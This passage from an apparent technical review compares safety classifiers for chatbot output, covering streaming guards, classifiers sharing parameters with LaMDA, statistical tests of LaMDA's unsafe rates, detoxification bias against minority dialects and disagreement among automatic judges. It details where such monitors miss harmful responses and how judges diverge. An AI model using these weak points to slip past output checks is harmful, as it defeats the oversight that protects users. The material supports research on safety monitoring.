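| Qwen3Guard's developers | 4B | 83.7 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3Guard's developers | 8B | 83.9 | 81.1 |
| *PGuard*'s developers | 8B | 86.6 | 83.0 |

The last row comes from *PGuard* (2026), by another team at Alibaba, which used a different mix of tests. Judging text as it streams lowers scores by about two to four points on average, but the effect varies by benchmark. In the *PGuard* comparison, the streaming version scored 63.3 on one benchmark, against 78.5 for the non-streaming version, and 89.0 on another, against 82.7.

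HaloGuard 2.0 appears to close the gap. Its average on six English benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6 after the second round of training, matching the best full-response version of Qwen3Guard. However, Lenin and colleagues used the original guard's mistakes on these benchmarks to design the new training examples, and they also chose the thresholds on these benchmarks. Choosing the thresholds on half of the data and testing on the other half gave 83.3, so the thresholds made little difference, but this check doesn't remove the advantage from the training examples. The guard still missed 30% of the harmful responses in one benchmark.

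A guard can also have a high F1 but poor timing. In an earlier round of the work, the averaged guard had a higher F1 than the retrained copy alone (81.0 against 76.3), but it caught only 47.6% of responses that turned harmful partway through, while the retrained copy caught 72.6%. A developer who mainly wants to stop long responses that turn harmful late might reasonably choose the retrained copy.

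### How quickly guards react

To measure Qwen3Guard's delay, people marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 responses. In about 86% of them, the guard first flagged the response within that sentence. Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, were harder to monitor. The guard detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67% of 569 samples that included this thinking.

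*PGuard* avoids running a second language model by reading the internal states that the generator computes anyway. *Kelp* (2025) describes this as an emerging approach to fast, continuous checking. As in DIRECTOR's frozen version, only the added classifier is trained, but *PGuard* doesn't alter the choice of tokens. It slowed text generation by less than 3% in all the main tests.

Its results also support Arora and colleagues' suggestion that a frozen model needs a more capable classifier on top. On one 9-billion-parameter generator, a simple classifier that processed each position separately scored 79.5 on responses. One that also kept a running memory of earlier tokens scored 86.0, close to the 86.6 of the full-response Qwen3Guard. Training helps too, as NExT-Guard, which needs no token labels or training of this kind, scored 63.4 in the same comparison. It also flagged 44% of harmless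 responses in a test for false alarms.

When *PGuard* detected an unsafe response, it flagged it within the first tenth of the response's length 86.3% of the time. This is weak evidence of speed, because many unsafe responses in test collections are harmful from the beginning, and a guard that judged only the user's message would appear equally fast. The figure also excludes unsafe responses that *PGuard* missed.

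### What happens after a flag

Even when a guard flags a response quickly, the user may already have seen the first harmful words. Lenin and colleagues advise developers who can't accept this to hold back a short stretch of text before showing it. *SentGuard* (2026) takes this further by checking whole sentences in a small buffer and releasing only those that pass. This delays the text by about a sentence but lets the guard judge a complete thought. *SentGuard* argues that token-by-token checks produce unstable decisions because they act on fragments.

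A buffer also lets the system repair a response instead of ending it. The Qwen3Guard team tested a method called CARE, which holds back 40 tokens. When the guard flags the response, the system goes back, prompts the model to reflect on the problem and lets it try again, up to five times. In a test made up mostly of harmful requests, the share of safe responses from a small Qwen model rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and the average wait was 70 extra tokens. When the model wrote out its thinking first, the share rose from 43.8% to 72.0%, with a wait of 101 extra tokens.

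A larger Qwen model made those judgements, and models from the same family helped label the guard's training data, so the judge and the guard may overlook the same problems. WildGuard, a guard from other developers, is a more independent check. For responses generated without thinking, it rated 64.7% of the originals and 95.7% of the repaired versions safe, which suggests that the improvement is real.

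Another option is to send flagged text to a slower guard that reasons before deciding. On a set of ordinary requests, *PGuard* flagged 0.215% of responses, and adding such a guard cut this to 0.056%. The second check adds little overhead because few responses need it, but it only reduces false alarms, since harmful text that the first guard misses never reaches it.

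## Sharing parameters or keeping a separate classifier

LaMDA uses the same parameters to write responses and to rate them, whereas most guard models are separate from the generator. Thoppilan and colleagues justify sharing as efficient, but they don't compare shared and separate classifiers, so LaMDA's results don't show whether sharing made the filter more accurate. The best evidence comes from other systems, most of which solve maths problems or predict people's general preferences instead of safety ratings.

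### What sharing saves

Rating a finished candidate takes LaMDA only a few extra tokens, because the software can reuse what the model has already computed for the context and the response. If a system writes 16 candidates of 30 tokens each and rates each one on four attributes, at two tokens per attribute, the ratings add 16 × 4 × 2 = 128 tokens to the 480 in the candidates.

Generating 16 candidates of 30 tokens each from a 500-token context means processing 980 tokens, and the ratings add about 13% to that. A separate classifier of equal size doubles the computation, because it must process the same 980 tokens again even if it processes the context only once. If it reprocesses the context for every candidate, it processes 8,480 tokens. The user's wait grows by less than the computation does, because a classifier can process all the tokens of a finished response at once, while the generator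 has to write them one at a time.

But a separate classifier can be much smaller than the generator. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a classifier with less than 13% of the generator's parameters would use less computation than the 128 tokens needed for shared ratings. For LaMDA, the limit is about 18 billion parameters. A guard model with 8 billion would use as much computation as 57 LaMDA tokens. Sharing uses less computation in long conversations, because with a 4,000-token context the shared ratings still need only 128 tokens, while the 8-billion-parameter guard would use the equivalent of 262.

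Small classifiers can work well. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compared a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter language model with LightGBM, a decision-tree method that runs on an ordinary processor. In one test, LightGBM came within one point of the language model's F1 score at about a fifth of the cost. Both models screened users' messages, which is probably easier than judging a response in context.

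*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) provides similar evidence from maths. The researchers sampled 100 solutions to each problem and used a second model, the verifier, to pick one. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They suspected that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse signs of a bad solution. A safety classifier that relied on such signs might catch a slur but miss a wrong dose of a common medicine.

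Sharing also saves memory. At two bytes per parameter, a second copy of LaMDA would need 274 gigabytes, though a separate 8-billion-parameter guard would need only 16. The saving matters most when developers would otherwise run several large models at once, as in RLHF. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) replaced four 7-billion-parameter models with one shared model and two small sets of added parameters. This cut the memory for the models from 53.2 to 15.9 gigabytes and the time per training example from 18.75 to 6.47 seconds.

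### Using the generator's knowledge

A classifier needs some medical knowledge to recognise bad medical advice. A shared classifier has whatever the generator learned in pre-training, and it gets larger whenever the generator does. Thoppilan and colleagues found that increasing LaMDA's size did little for safety without fine-tuning, but improved it considerably with fine-tuning. However, the generator and the classifier grew together, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed.

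*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, reports that larger preference models were generally more accurate when trained on the same amount of data. It also argues that a preference model should have the same knowledge as the generator, because a mismatch could lead it to favour invented facts. Meta's developers therefore started their preference models from copies of the chat model. Cobbe and colleagues found that verifiers did slightly better when they started from the generator than from the original pre-trained model.

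In both cases the developers copied the generator's parameters and then trained the copy separately. The classifier starts with the generator's knowledge and the two models do not share parameters afterward, but the developers have to run a second large model. The copy also does not improve when the generator does, so developers have to make a new one after a major upgrade.

### Training the classifier on text as well as ratings

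A model trained only on ratings can lose some of its general grasp of language and come to depend on quirks of the rated examples. Multi-task training may prevent this because it also trains the model to predict text. Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers with and without a language-modelling loss, and those trained with it were consistently better. They reasoned that a model with a better grasp of how solutions are written should be better at telling good ones from bad.

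Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tested the same idea on preference models. They put two output heads on one model, one to score responses and one to predict text, and minimised a weighted sum of the two losses. In the simplest version, the text loss rewards the model for giving a high probability to the responses people preferred. These are the results for a 2-billion-parameter model, as the percentage of comparisons in which it chose the better response:

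| Comparisons in training | Text loss | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400,000 | no | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | yes | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| 40,000 | no | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | yes | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

The last two columns show results on unfamiliar prompts and responses. The text loss helped most on HHH-Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On that test, a model trained with this loss on 40,000 comparisons did better than an ordinary model trained on ten times as many.

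The benefit for safety depended on the amount of training data. On the safety part of RewardBench, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 comparisons scored 74.7 without the text loss and between 81.5 and 83.6 with it, depending on the design of the scoring head. With 400,000 comparisons, the text loss did not improve the score (86.7 without it and about 86 with it). LaMDA's 48,348 rated responses are closer in number to the smaller set, so its text training may have helped its classifier. But LaMDA was also about 20 times as large as the biggest model in these experiments, and a larger model may benefit less from the text loss.

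Yang and colleagues also used the preference models to choose among up to 405 responses, and had a model trained on far more data judge the choices. As the number of candidates rose, the judged quality of the responses picked by some ordinary preference models stopped improving or fell. It kept rising for the models trained with the text loss. Systems that sample many candidates would therefore benefit most from this training.

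Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, go further and use text prediction to make the safety judgement itself. An ordinary guard model takes a conversation and predicts the label "safe" or "unsafe". Their model, LLaDA-Guard, takes each label in turn and calculates how probable the response would be if that label were correct. For a response r in context c, the score is

$$d = \log p(r \mid c, \text{unsafe}) - \log p(r \mid c, \text{safe})$$

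A positive score d means that the response is more probable given the label "unsafe" than given "safe". If its log-probability is −40 given "unsafe" and −42 given "safe", d is 2. When safe and unsafe responses are equally common, Bayes' rule then gives an 88% probability that the response is unsafe. Every word in the response contributes to the score, so in theory one alarming phrase is less likely to determine it.

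LLaDA-Guard estimates these probabilities by hiding some of the response's tokens and predicting them from the text on both sides. It does this three times for each label, so one judgement takes six predictions instead of one. Lek and colleagues trained it on 40,000 examples and compared it with other guards:

| Guard | Average F1 | Calibration error | Harmless requests passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
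| LLaDA-Guard, 8B | 84.9 | 8.8% | 87.9% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 84.8 | 10.9% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 82.8 | 13.8% | 80.2% |

The lead in F1 is tiny, but the improvement in calibration is larger. The last column shows results on harmless requests that look dangerous, such as one about killing a mosquito. LLaDA-Guard allowed more of these than Llama Guard 3 and 4, although both of those allowed over 93%.

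Lek and colleagues also attached the same safe response to a safe request and to an unsafe one. A guard that judges the response should give the same verdict both times. Switching from the safe request to the unsafe one raised the share of "unsafe" verdicts by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. Two older guards barely changed their verdicts because they use separate instructions for judging requests and responses, so a developer can fix this problem without a new kind of model.

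When the researchers used LLaDA-Guard's own parameters to predict the label directly, its average F1 fell by 4.06 points. This is weak evidence for the method, because they had trained those parameters only to predict text from labels. A fairer test would train the same model both ways.

Cobbe's verifiers, Yang's preference models and LLaDA-Guard were all separate from the generators whose text they judged. They are evidence for training a classifier on text. LaMDA's design does this automatically, but a separate classifier can be trained the same way.

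### Direct tests of joint training

In *Generate & Rank*, Shen, Yin and colleagues (2021) compared joint and separate training. Their system wrote ten candidate formulas for each maths problem and used a ranker to choose one. In one version the generator and the ranker shared parameters and trained together, and in the other they trained independently. These are the shares of problems solved on a set of Chinese school problems:

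| | Generator alone | Generator and ranker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained separately | 80.8% | 83.2% |
| Trained together | 83.4% | 85.4% |

Joint training raised the final result by 2.2 points. Nearly all of the gain seems to come from a better generator, since the ranker added 2.4 points to the separately trained generator and only 2.0 to the jointly trained one. Even without a ranker, the jointly trained generator did slightly better than the separately trained generator and ranker combined.

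The joint model was a generator that had finished its ordinary training and was then trained further on both generation and ranking, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. The ranking examples also included near-misses, such as a correct formula with one operation changed. These probably help a model learn to write formulas more than safety ratings help it learn to write kind replies.

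Santacroce and colleagues found no such gain when they trained a model to write and to score preferences at the same time. GPT-4 compared the responses with those of several other systems. At 7 billion parameters, the shared model had an average win rate of 48.50%, against 48.55% for a model trained only to write. At 1.3 billion, the rates were 43.49% and 49.08%. The researchers suggest that the smaller model lacked the capacity for both tasks. This result makes sharing look riskier for small models, but it is only one comparison, and the two sizes come from different model families.

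### When the two tasks need different training

Even a large model may need different amounts of training for each task. Cobbe and colleagues stopped training their generator after two passes through the data because its solutions then became less varied, and a verifier needs varied solutions to choose from. They trained the verifier on equal amounts of text and ratings, which meant repeating the original solutions about 100 times because there were 100 rated solutions for each original. Training the generator that way would probably have destroyed the variety in its solutions. They used separate models for this reason, but noted that it should be possible to combine them.

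LaMDA faces the same risk because it also samples several candidates. Its developers had 800,000 cleaned turns for the writing task, so they didn't have to repeat the same text as often. A developer with much less data might do better to train two models.

Different kinds of rating can also conflict. *Llama 2* describes separate preference models for helpfulness and safety, because a refusal can be the safest response and the least helpful one. Meta's developers tested each on pairs of responses, and reported how often it chose the one that people preferred:

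| Test | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety, all pairs | 64.5% | 62.8% |
| Safety, one response significantly better | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Helpfulness, all pairs | 56.2% | 63.2% |
| Helpfulness, one response significantly better | 64.6% | 80.7% |

The safety model's advantage on safety is small overall, but it was wrong on only 5.7% of the clearest pairs, compared with 10.1% for the helpfulness model. The helpfulness model's advantage on helpfulness is much larger. These results show that the training data matters, but not that two models beat one, since Meta reported no model trained equally for both purposes. Mixing the two kinds of data could also help. Adding 10% helpfulness data to the safety model's training made it more accurate when both responses were safe.

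The developers then combined the two scores during RLHF. They used the safety score for prompts they had marked as risky and for any response with a safety score below 0.15, and the helpfulness score for everything else. At that threshold, 89% of the flagged responses were unsafe, but the model flagged only 55% of all unsafe responses. LaMDA applies a similar rule with a single model that outputs separate scores for safety and quality.

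### Shared mistakes and self-preference

A shared classifier may miss exactly the mistakes that the generator makes. If pre-training taught a model that a useless remedy works, it may recommend the remedy and then rate the recommendation safe. The average accuracy of a classifier can hide this. Suppose a generator writes 100 unsafe responses, of which 70 are rude and 30 contain false medical claims:

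| Classifier | Rude responses caught | False claims caught | Total caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 69 |
| Separate | 56 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 71 |

These invented classifiers look almost equally good, but the shared one lets through 24 false medical claims and the separate one lets through 15.

A separate classifier may still make the same mistakes as the generator. Many language models learn from much the same web pages, and a classifier that starts as a copy of the generator also starts with any falsehoods the generator has learned. Cobbe and colleagues found a small advantage for such copies, which suggests that a closer fit to the generator's writing can outweigh the shared mistakes, at least in maths. This may not hold for safety ratings, because a program can check every maths answer, whereas raters can believe the same falsehoods the model has learned.

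A more specific worry is self-preference, where a model rates its own writing more generously than writing of the same quality from other sources. LaMDA's training offers some protection, since people rated its responses and the loss penalised it for scoring unsafe ones as safe. Lu and colleagues' results suggest that training without such outside ratings is riskier.

None of these experiments measures self-preference in a shared safety classifier. Developers could test for it by collecting unsafe responses from their own generator and from another one, matching them by topic and severity, and comparing how many the classifier misses in each set. They would also need to run a separate classifier on the same responses, in case one set is harder to judge.

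### Updating one part without the other

When developers retrain a shared model to write better, its safety scores also change. A threshold that let through 4% of unsafe candidates before retraining may let through 8% afterwards, even for the same candidates. Retraining can also damage abilities that nobody meant to change. According to *Llama 2*, the third round of RLHF made the chat model worse at writing rhyming poems. A classifier that shares parameters with the chat model could similarly get worse at recognising a rare kind of harm, and developers would notice only if they tested for it.

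A separate classifier gives the same score to the same text until someone retrains it, which makes problems easier to trace. But developers still have to maintain it when the generator changes. Meta's developers warned that a preference model's accuracy can fall quickly on responses from a newer chat model, so they collected fresh human comparisons before each new round of training.

Developers can replace a separate classifier in a day, without changing the generator, if the safety objectives change or a better classifier becomes available. One separate classifier can also serve several generators, including other companies' models. A classifier that shares the generator's parameters can rate text from other models too, but it has to process that text from the beginning, so sharing parameters no longer saves computation.

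### Designs in between

Some designs share most of the generator's parameters without changing how it writes. In *LoRA-Guard*, Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024) froze a chat model and trained a small set of extra parameters, called adapters, to detect harm. An adapter replaces a table of weights W with

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}AB$$

where A and B are much smaller tables and α/r is a fixed scale. The software turns the adapters on to rate a response and off to write one, so the chat model's writing stays exactly the same.

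The adapters added only about 10 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter chat model. On 3,021 test examples, the adapted model caught 88% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 15% of safe ones. Llama Guard 3, a separate model of the same size, caught 52% and wrongly flagged 3%. This isn't a fair comparison of the two designs, because the adapters were trained on data from the same collection as the test and Llama Guard 3 was not. An older Llama Guard that was also trained on this collection performed about as well as the adapters.

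*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) finds that published comparisons of guard models usually change the base model, the training data and the method all at once. The effect of adapters on accuracy is therefore unclear, although there is good evidence that they save memory. They don't save computation, because turning them on changes the model's internal results, so the software has to process the context and the response again.

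Classifiers that use the generator's activations (its internal results) save computation. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) measured the delay on one graphics card. Separate guards with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds. A small classifier took 4 milliseconds when it could use activations the generator had already computed, and 26 milliseconds when it could not.

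The same work found that WildGuard, a separate guard, was almost perfect at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, so a small classifier had little room to improve on it. Another separate guard, ShieldGemma, did much worse when the harmless requests looked dangerous. With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless requests, it caught only 15% to 31% of harmful ones.

In preliminary tests, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) found that small classifiers on activations outperformed three general-purpose language models and two guard models, including Llama Guard 3, which had an F1 of 76.85. Most of this evidence concerns users' requests, although *PGuard* also performed well on responses.

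A classifier that reads a frozen generator's activations can only use information the generator already represents. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a preference model with frozen parameters chose correctly on 63.8% of comparisons like those in its training data, against 72.1% for an ordinary preference model. Freezing also weakened DIRECTOR's safety classifier. Harmful content may be easier to detect in activations than subtle differences in quality, but developers should check this on their own safety objectives before relying on it.

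The computation column below uses the earlier example of 16 candidates after a 500-token context, with a generator of LaMDA's size:

| Design | Extra computation | Extra memory | Can change the writing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully shared, as in LaMDA | 128 tokens | almost none | yes |
| Small classifier on activations | very little | small | no |
| Adapters | at least 980 tokens | small | no |
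| Separate, equal size | 980 tokens | 274 GB | no |
| Separate, 8 billion parameters | equivalent of 57 tokens | 16 GB | no |

### When to choose each design

Full sharing makes most sense for a developer who controls one large generator, serves long conversations and has only tens of thousands of ratings. Sharing then saves a lot of computation, and the text training may help the classifier. The developer also has to be willing to collect new ratings and reset the threshold whenever the generator changes. The risk of making the generator's writing worse is harder to justify if it has only a billion or so parameters.

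If the generator already works well, a classifier on its activations keeps most of the computational saving from sharing parameters without changing how the generator writes. The classifier needs access to those activations and must be retrained for each generator. Adapters suit phones and other devices that lack the memory for a second model but can process the text twice in the time available.

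A separate classifier is the better choice for a company that uses several generators, changes them often or has no access to their internals. It is also the easiest to audit, and the most likely to catch the generator's mistakes if it was trained on different data. Making the classifier much smaller than the generator can avoid most of the extra cost of running a second model, if it is still accurate enough on the harms that matter most.

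Developers can also combine the designs. In the earlier example, shared scores could filter and rank the 16 candidates, and a separate 8-billion-parameter guard could check only the top-ranked one. Checking one 30-token response with its context would take about as much computation as running LaMDA on 31 tokens. If the guard rejected the response, the system could check the next candidate or use a fallback.

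## Whether harmful responses become rarer

Harmful responses became rarer in LaMDA's own test. Thoppilan and colleagues set aside 1,458 turns from the adversarial conversations and had each version of LaMDA write the next response. Crowdworkers then rated those responses using the same objectives and voting rule as for the training labels.

### LaMDA's results

| Model size | Pre-trained only, safe | Unsafe rate | Full LaMDA, safe | Unsafe rate |
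| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2B | 84.8% | 15.2% | 93.8% | 6.2% |
| 8B | 87.5% | 12.5% | 93.5% | 6.5% |
| 137B | 88.0% | 12.0% | 95.2% | 4.8% |

The full LaMDA had one more stage of training, which taught it to look up facts with a search tool. At the largest size, Thoppilan and colleagues also tested a version with only the quality and safety tuning, and this is the best test of the method. Raters called 94.6% of its responses safe, so the unsafe rate fell from 12.0% to 5.4%, or from about 175 unsafe responses to 79. The search stage reduced the number to about 70.

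The pre-trained model was a reasonable baseline because it also sampled 16 candidates for each context. It chose among them by probability and length instead of by predicted ratings.

The tuned model became safer without becoming duller. On a separate set of 1,477 ordinary conversations, the share of sensible responses rose from 80.2% to 92.8%, specific ones from 49.8% to 77.1%, and interesting ones from 15.8% to 23.2%. But ordinary conversations are a weak test of over-blocking, and Thoppilan and colleagues report no test on harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

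All these unsafe rates come from conversations with people trying to provoke unsafe responses, so ordinary users would probably see fewer of them from every version. But those people were talking to an earlier LaMDA, and the tested models only continued the recorded conversations, so nobody could change tactics in response to the filter.

### How much could be chance

If a model's true unsafe rate is p, the rate measured on n responses has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two models, the standard error is

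$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With n = 1,458, this gives rough 95% intervals for the main comparisons:

| Comparison | Unsafe rate | Fall, in percentage points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adding quality and safety tuning, 137B | 12.0% to 5.4% | 6.6 | 4.6 to 8.6 |
| Adding the search stage, 137B | 5.4% to 4.8% | 0.6 | −1.0 to 2.2 |
| 2B to 137B, full LaMDA | 6.2% to 4.8% | 1.4 | −0.3 to 3.1 |
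| 2B to 137B, pre-trained only | 15.2% to 12.0% | 3.2 | 0.7 to 5.7 |

The fall from 12.0% to 5.4% is more than six standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. The further fall to 4.8% could easily be random variation.

The formula treats the two sets of responses as independent, although every model answered the same contexts. A paired analysis uses only the contexts where only one of the two models responded safely, and it can detect smaller differences. Under this analysis, the improvement from the search stage would be significant only if at least 64 of the full LaMDA's 70 failures came in contexts where the version without search had also failed, which is unlikely when both models sample their words at random. For the gain from 2B to 137B, about 28 shared failures would be enough, which is quite possible. Thoppilan and colleagues don't report how many failures the models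 shared, so that gain remains uncertain.

The paper describes the effect of size more confidently, stating that "scaling along with safety fine-tuning significantly improves safety". If this means that larger tuned models are safer than smaller ones, the results hardly support it. Going from 2B to 137B lowered the rate of harmful responses by 3.2 points without tuning and only 1.4 points with it, though the proportional falls were almost the same (21% and 23%). The tuned 8B model was slightly worse than the tuned 2B model. The 1.7-point gap between the tuned 8B and 137B models just reaches the usual standard for statistical significance, but that comparison starts from the worse of the two small models.

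The sentence could also mean that a larger, tuned model beats a small, untuned one, which is true. But tuning the 2B model accounts for 9.0 points of that 10.4-point difference, which weakens the argument that a shared classifier makes a filter much better as the generator grows.

### What caused the fall

The 12.0% and 5.4% versions differ in several ways. The 5.4% version learned to predict ratings and was trained on 800,000 turns of cleaned dialogue. It also discarded candidate responses with low safety scores and ranked the rest by quality. Any of these differences could have made its responses safer.

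The filter could account for the entire drop in unsafe responses, from 12.0% to 5.4%, without being very accurate. Suppose the cleaned dialogue and the ranking had no effect on safety, and the classifier passed 95% of safe candidates. It would then need to catch only 60% of unsafe candidates to produce that drop. If the cleaned dialogue had already lowered the rate to 8%, catching 38% would be enough. The published result is consistent with both cases, so we can't infer much from it about the classifier's accuracy.

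An ablation, which removes one component at a time, would show how much each contributes to the drop in unsafe responses. Cleaned dialogue, the safety filter and quality ranking can each be on or off, which gives eight possible systems. The paper reports only two of them, one with all three components on and one with all three off. Rating the other six on the same contexts would take 26,244 individual ratings, less than a fifth of the number collected for training. The most useful of the six to test would be the fully tuned generator with its filter off. If 11% of its responses were unsafe, the filter would account for nearly all of the improvement, whereas if 6% were, the filter would be almost unnecessary.

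Training another version of the model on 800,000 turns picked at random would show whether the cleaning mattered or only the extra training on dialogue did. Thoppilan and colleagues don't give the threshold they used, and a strict threshold can make a poor classifier look good. They would also have to report the unsafe rate at several thresholds and the share of safe candidates discarded at each.

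The ratings combine all the safety objectives into one yes-or-no label, which Thoppilan and colleagues call a key limitation. Readers can't tell from the published figures whether the 70 remaining unsafe responses were mostly swearing or mostly dangerous advice. The test is also too small to measure rare harms. If none of the 1,458 responses had contained instructions for a poison, the true rate could still have been as high as one in 500.

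The test contexts also came from the same collection of conversations as the training data, so a good score doesn't show that the filter works on unfamiliar kinds of conversation.

Raters may also have been too harsh. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examined the 350 conversations that Aroyo and colleagues took from the collection used for LaMDA, and found that raters were judging the whole conversation, although they were told to judge only the last response. In an adversarial conversation the user is often offensive, so a harmless reply could get an unsafe label. If 2% of LaMDA's safe responses were mislabelled this way, and raters caught every unsafe one, the real fall would be from 10.2% to 3.5%, a bigger proportional improvement than the published one.

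### When a classifier keeps the score

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a classifier to rate responses instead. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested how far such automatic ratings can be trusted. They used Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier trained on online comments, to score the output of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model that continued text and wasn't a chatbot.

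They tried three remedies. The first removed documents with high toxicity scores from the training text. The second was a run-time filter, which used a separate classifier and sampled up to four continuations, stopping at the first with a toxicity score below 0.01. If none scored that low, it returned the lowest-scoring one. The third, called PPLM, steered the model by adjusting its internal state while it wrote. Here is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic:

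| Remedy | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87% | 44% |
| PPLM steering | 76% | 25% |
| Strictest cleaning of training text | 41% | 17% |
| Run-time filter | 31% | 5% |
| Strictest cleaning and run-time filter | 8% | 1% |

The LaMDA paper lacks this kind of ablation. By the automatic score, filtering helped more than cleaning, and combining the two helped much more than either alone.

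Welbl and colleagues then showed people 300 continuations from each setting. The remedies also worked according to the human ratings, and the average human and automatic scores mostly put the systems in the same order. The scores differed for the continuations that Perspective API rated most toxic, above 0.75. When these came from strongly treated systems, people considered most of them harmless.

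As toxic text becomes rarer, a smaller share of a classifier's flags are correct, even if the classifier is no worse than before. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic text and wrongly flags 1% of harmless text. If 10% of the text is toxic, 90% of its flags are correct. If a remedy cuts the toxic share to 0.5%, only 29% are correct. A developer who keeps trying to reduce the share of text that is flagged will then mostly be removing harmless text.

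Much of that harmless text was about minorities. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the continuations that still scored above 0.5 after the strictest cleaning.

### Text by and about minority groups

The strictest cleaning also made the model worse at predicting text, leaving it about as good as an untreated model a third of its size. Before the cleaning, it predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors equally well, but afterwards it was worse at those about actresses. Among the ethnic groups tested, its predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which it had originally predicted best.

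Detoxifying a language model can also worsen its predictions more for text in a minority dialect or about minority identities. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), a different team from the Facebook researchers who collected the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data, tested four detoxification methods on GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. PPLM multiplied the perplexity of harmless tweets in white-aligned English by 2.1, and that of harmless tweets mentioning minority identities by 4.3. They tested another steering method, GeDi, on tweets in African-American English and their white-aligned equivalents. The untreated model's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American versions as on the white-aligned ones, and with GeDi at its strongest setting it was nearly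 400 times as high.

According to Xu and colleagues, a classifier trained on crowdworkers' labels learns to treat African-American English and mentions of minorities as signs of abuse. Crowdworkers who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minorities because it is aimed at them.

One of their four remedies was a run-time filter that sampled ten continuations and returned the least toxic. Perplexity can't measure the filter's effect, because the underlying model stays the same, so they asked crowdworkers to compare the treated and untreated models' continuations of 100 prompts. All four remedies reduced toxicity, but the filter did poorly because GPT-2 rarely wrote a harmless continuation of a toxic prompt. Quality was consistently lower when the prompt was in African-American English, and all four treated models changed the subject more often.

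Welbl and colleagues proved that prediction scores can hide a filter's bias even when someone calculates them for the whole system. If a filter accepts every possible text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by at most

$$\frac{-\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

If a filter accepts only one in ten responses that mention women but accepts all others, responses that mention women become up to ten times rarer relative to the rest. Yet the loss per token on a 100-token response rises by at most 0.023, which looks negligible. Developers have to count what the filter discards to find this kind of bias.

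Automatic scores can also show a bias that human ratings don't. When Welbl and colleagues gave their cleaned model prompts in African-American English and white-aligned English, Perspective API scored at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of the African-American English prompts and 14% of the white-aligned ones. People rated 100 continuations for each dialect and found similarly low toxicity in both.

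These were small models by today's standards, and the classifiers had learned from online comments. LaMDA's classifier learned from ratings of its own responses in context, which should help. But it depended on crowdworkers too, and Thoppilan and colleagues give no safety or over-blocking figures by dialect or by the group under discussion, so it could have had the same problem.

### How well automatic judges match people

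*On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test on responses whose harm depends on context. It used about 11,500 pairs of a message and a response in which the response looked harmless alone. In one pair, a user asks whether suicide is the only way out, and the chatbot calls it a good option. Random guessing gave an F1 score of 50.8 on these pairs. Perspective API scored 40.8 when it saw only the response and 58.3 when it also saw the message. The classifier trained on Facebook's Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data scored 66.5.

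Training on the new examples raised the score to 85.7. On the harder task of naming the type of harm, classifiers scored 84.0 with the user's message and 70.6 without it. LaMDA's classifier always reads the context, so it avoids most of that drop.

Today's judges are better, but they still disagree. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automatic judges on the same 1,040 responses to harmful requests. The requests came with text designed to break the models' safety training. One of the researchers also labelled every response by hand. Agreement with those labels ranged from a kappa of 0.21 to 0.81. Here is the share of responses that two of the judges counted as harmful:

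| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama 3 is the safer model according to the HarmBench classifier and the more dangerous one according to OpenAI Moderation, but the human labels show hardly any difference. The HarmBench classifier missed most of the harmful Llama 3 responses, nearly all of which were misinformation such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator considered harmless. Most of these were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

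All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but nearly all of those were easy, harmless cases. The judges split on 39 of the 48 responses that the annotator labelled harmful. There was only one annotator, so some of those labels may be wrong, but the disagreement between the judges doesn't depend on the labels. The gaps between the judges are several times larger than the 0.6-point difference between the last two versions of LaMDA.

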